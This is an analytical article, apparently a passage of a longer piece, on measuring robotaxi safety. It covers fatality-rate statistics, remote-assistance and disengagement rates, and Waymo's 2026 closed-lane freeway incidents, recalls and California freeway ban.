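If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles can therefore rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The US has had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its rate is lower than that, a fleet needs about 3/0.0000000126 ≈ 238 million miles without a death.

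Waymo's cars have driven further than that, but they have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault in its comparison, so a consistent comparison of deaths would have to include this one, and each death increases the distance the fleet needs to drive.

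| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 3 | 615 million |

The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for robotaxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo needs more than a year to drive 238 million miles, and it changes its software many times in that period. Waymo pools the miles from all versions to get enough data, so the result is only indirect evidence about the current version.

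### How much driving the cars do without help

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to disclose how often their cars ask for help. They have commercial reasons to keep the number secret, since it would help competitors judge how mature the software is and how much staff time a ride takes.

A single number would also be easy to misread. Waymo has said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a human answers. Suppose that its cars send 100 requests in 1,000 miles, that they resolve 90 of these themselves, and that only two of the ten human answers change what the car does. The company could then truthfully report any of these rates:

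- one request every 10 miles
- one human answer every 100 miles
- one change to the car's behaviour every 500 miles.

The first rate determines coverage, and the second matters most for staffing. The third comes closest to measuring how much the car depends on human judgement, although an answer that only confirms the car's plan can also be useful.

In February 2026, Waymo had enough agents on duty to help its cars during at most about 6% of their driving, assuming each agent worked without a pause on one car at a time. The real share was probably much lower, because a company needs spare staff for busy periods.

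Cruise's figures are more direct, though the service they describe no longer exists. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars opened a remote-assistance session that often, but resolved many of these sessions themselves before a human had looked. He said the cars spent 2–4% of their driverless driving time in such sessions.

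Cruise could say that its cars drove without help 97% of the time while a critic said that they needed help every few miles, and both could be right. At 10 mph, a car that requests help every 4 miles does so every 24 minutes. If it spends 3% of its time in help sessions, each session lasts about 43 seconds on average.

### What disengagements measure

For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode ended because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists have often used these reports to compare companies. The reports can show what kinds of problems a company runs into and, if its test routes and rules for drivers stay the same, whether its software is improving.

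Disengagement reports are a poor measure of coverage. A request for remote advice doesn't count as a disengagement, because the car stays in automated mode. The reports also cover only tests, and most of Waymo's driverless miles now come from its commercial service.

Even as a measure of testing, the disengagement rate depends heavily on where the cars drive and how cautious the test drivers are. Waymo reported about 30,000 miles per disengagement for 2020 and about 8,000 for 2021, when it was testing far more in San Francisco. The drop probably reflects the change in location, since Waymo's software is unlikely to have become almost four times worse in a year.

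Disengagements would be more useful for measuring detection. If a test driver takes over because the car is about to enter a closed lane, and the car has given no warning, the system has missed a situation it should have recognised. California's reports did not count these cases separately.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 are the best public evidence on how Waymo's cars behave when they fail to recognise a closure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes the first 13 incidents.

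Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways on April 11, and five more times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

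The company said this happened because the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on June 25 it began driving on freeways again. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight than other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance for cars already in a construction zone.

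Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, despite these measures. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, but that three cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones a few days later. These were apparently the same three cars that California's DMV said had entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

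According to Waymo, the eleven incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. But construction workers depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, and the cars entered them even after three rounds of corrections.

### The traffic break and the freeway ban

The day after the Highway 101 incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example so that someone can clear debris ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and the police blocked its way.

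California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

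Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the only five operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

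If closed freeway lanes are among the scenes the cars handle worst, taking the cars off freeways will raise both coverage and the detection rate without any improvement in the software. Future figures for these rates therefore mean little unless a company also states where its cars are allowed to drive.

### Did the cars ask for help?

Public accounts do not show whether any of the cars asked for help before entering a closed lane. The first version of the spring recall report, which NHTSA received in June, does not mention remote assistance. The July version mentions it only as part of the remedy, for cars already in a construction zone. Rivers, Wilkins and Claims Journal do not mention any requests for help in their accounts of the November recall.

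The cars may not have asked for help. They may have asked and driven on before anyone answered, as Waymo's cars do with most requests, or a remote agent may have given a wrong answer, as in Austin. A recall report mainly describes a defect and its remedy, so a report that mentions no requests is only weak evidence that there were none.

The causes Waymo gave are better evidence. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask for help with it. The other cause is harder to interpret, because a car may detect the cones and still judge another hazard to be worse. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

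If Slade's impression was right, the software may have been switching between two bad options, and a detector that measured uncertainty might have raised an alarm. But at freeway speed, even an immediate request for help might have come too late.

### Why asking cannot catch an unrecognised closure

A request can prevent only a failure that the system sees coming. Let d be the detection rate, and let h be the probability that a request prevents the failure once the car has made it. The share of failures that still happen is

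1 − dh.

Suppose a car asks for help at 40% of the closures it would otherwise enter. It still enters the other 60%, even if every answer is right and arrives in time. Hiring more agents, training them better and giving them faster connections can raise h, but they don't change d.

Waymo's June remedies included several measures that do not depend on the car asking for help. A list of planned closures can identify a closed ramp before the car's cameras detect it, but it will not include a lane that a crew closed unexpectedly an hour ago. Slowing down helps if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Remote assistance can help get the car out after it enters a zone, but the car may already have driven past workers. Keeping cars off freeways is the most reliable measure, but it makes many trips slower or impossible.

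Staff can also use one car's mistake to warn the rest of the fleet. Of the 24 incidents, 15 happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. If the incidents on each day happened at one site, and far enough apart in time, a fleet-wide warning after the first mistake could have prevented up to 12 of the 15. Staff would have needed to notice only the first mistake on each day, for example through a call from a construction crew.

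The traffic break was different because the Waymo car probably detected the patrol cars, which had their lights on, but misunderstood what they were doing. It could also have waited safely by following them slowly. Asking for help might well have worked if the software had treated police cars weaving across a freeway as a reason to ask. The June update had improved how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when the cars detected that they might be in a construction zone.

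Waymo argues on its safety page that its low crash rates show that its cars can handle many of the challenging situations human drivers face. This is a good argument about common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but rare situations hardly affect the average. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, so they would not have raised the crash rate even if Waymo had included freeways.

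### Data that would measure the detection rate

The 24 known incidents are not enough to calculate how often Waymo's cars enter closed lanes, because Waymo has not published how many closures the cars encountered. The rate would be about 5% if they encountered 500 closures and 0.24% if they encountered 10,000. Calculating the detection rate would also require knowing how many closures the cars would have entered if they had not asked for help.

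A company could estimate the detection rate from its own logs.

1. For each request, it records the path the car would have taken without an answer, and runs that path in simulation. If the simulated car fails, the request counts as a detected failure.
2. It takes a random sample of driving in which the car did not ask, and people review the recordings for situations the car mishandled. These are missed failures.
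3. It scales the missed failures up to the whole fleet, and divides the detected failures by the total of detected and missed ones.

Suppose the simulations find 300 detected failures, and reviewers find two missed failures in a 1% sample of the remaining driving. This suggests about 200 missed failures across the fleet, and a detection rate of 300/500 = 60%. But with only two missed failures in the sample, the 95% interval for missed failures across the fleet is about 24 to 720, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.

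Reviewing more driving would narrow the interval, but most of the recordings would be uneventful. Reviewers could instead concentrate on places where failures are more likely, such as road closures listed by agencies and locations that police or passengers have complained about. They would still need some random samples of ordinary driving, which could catch kinds of failure that nobody has noticed.

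Waymo's freeway tests with a specialist on board could provide some of this data. The company would have to record how many closures the cars encountered, how often they asked for help, and how often the specialist had to take over without a request. If the cars passed 300 varied closures without the specialist having to take over, the rule of three would put the rate of unaided failure below 1% for closures of that kind. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take 3,000 closures, and Waymo might have to restart the count after a major software update.
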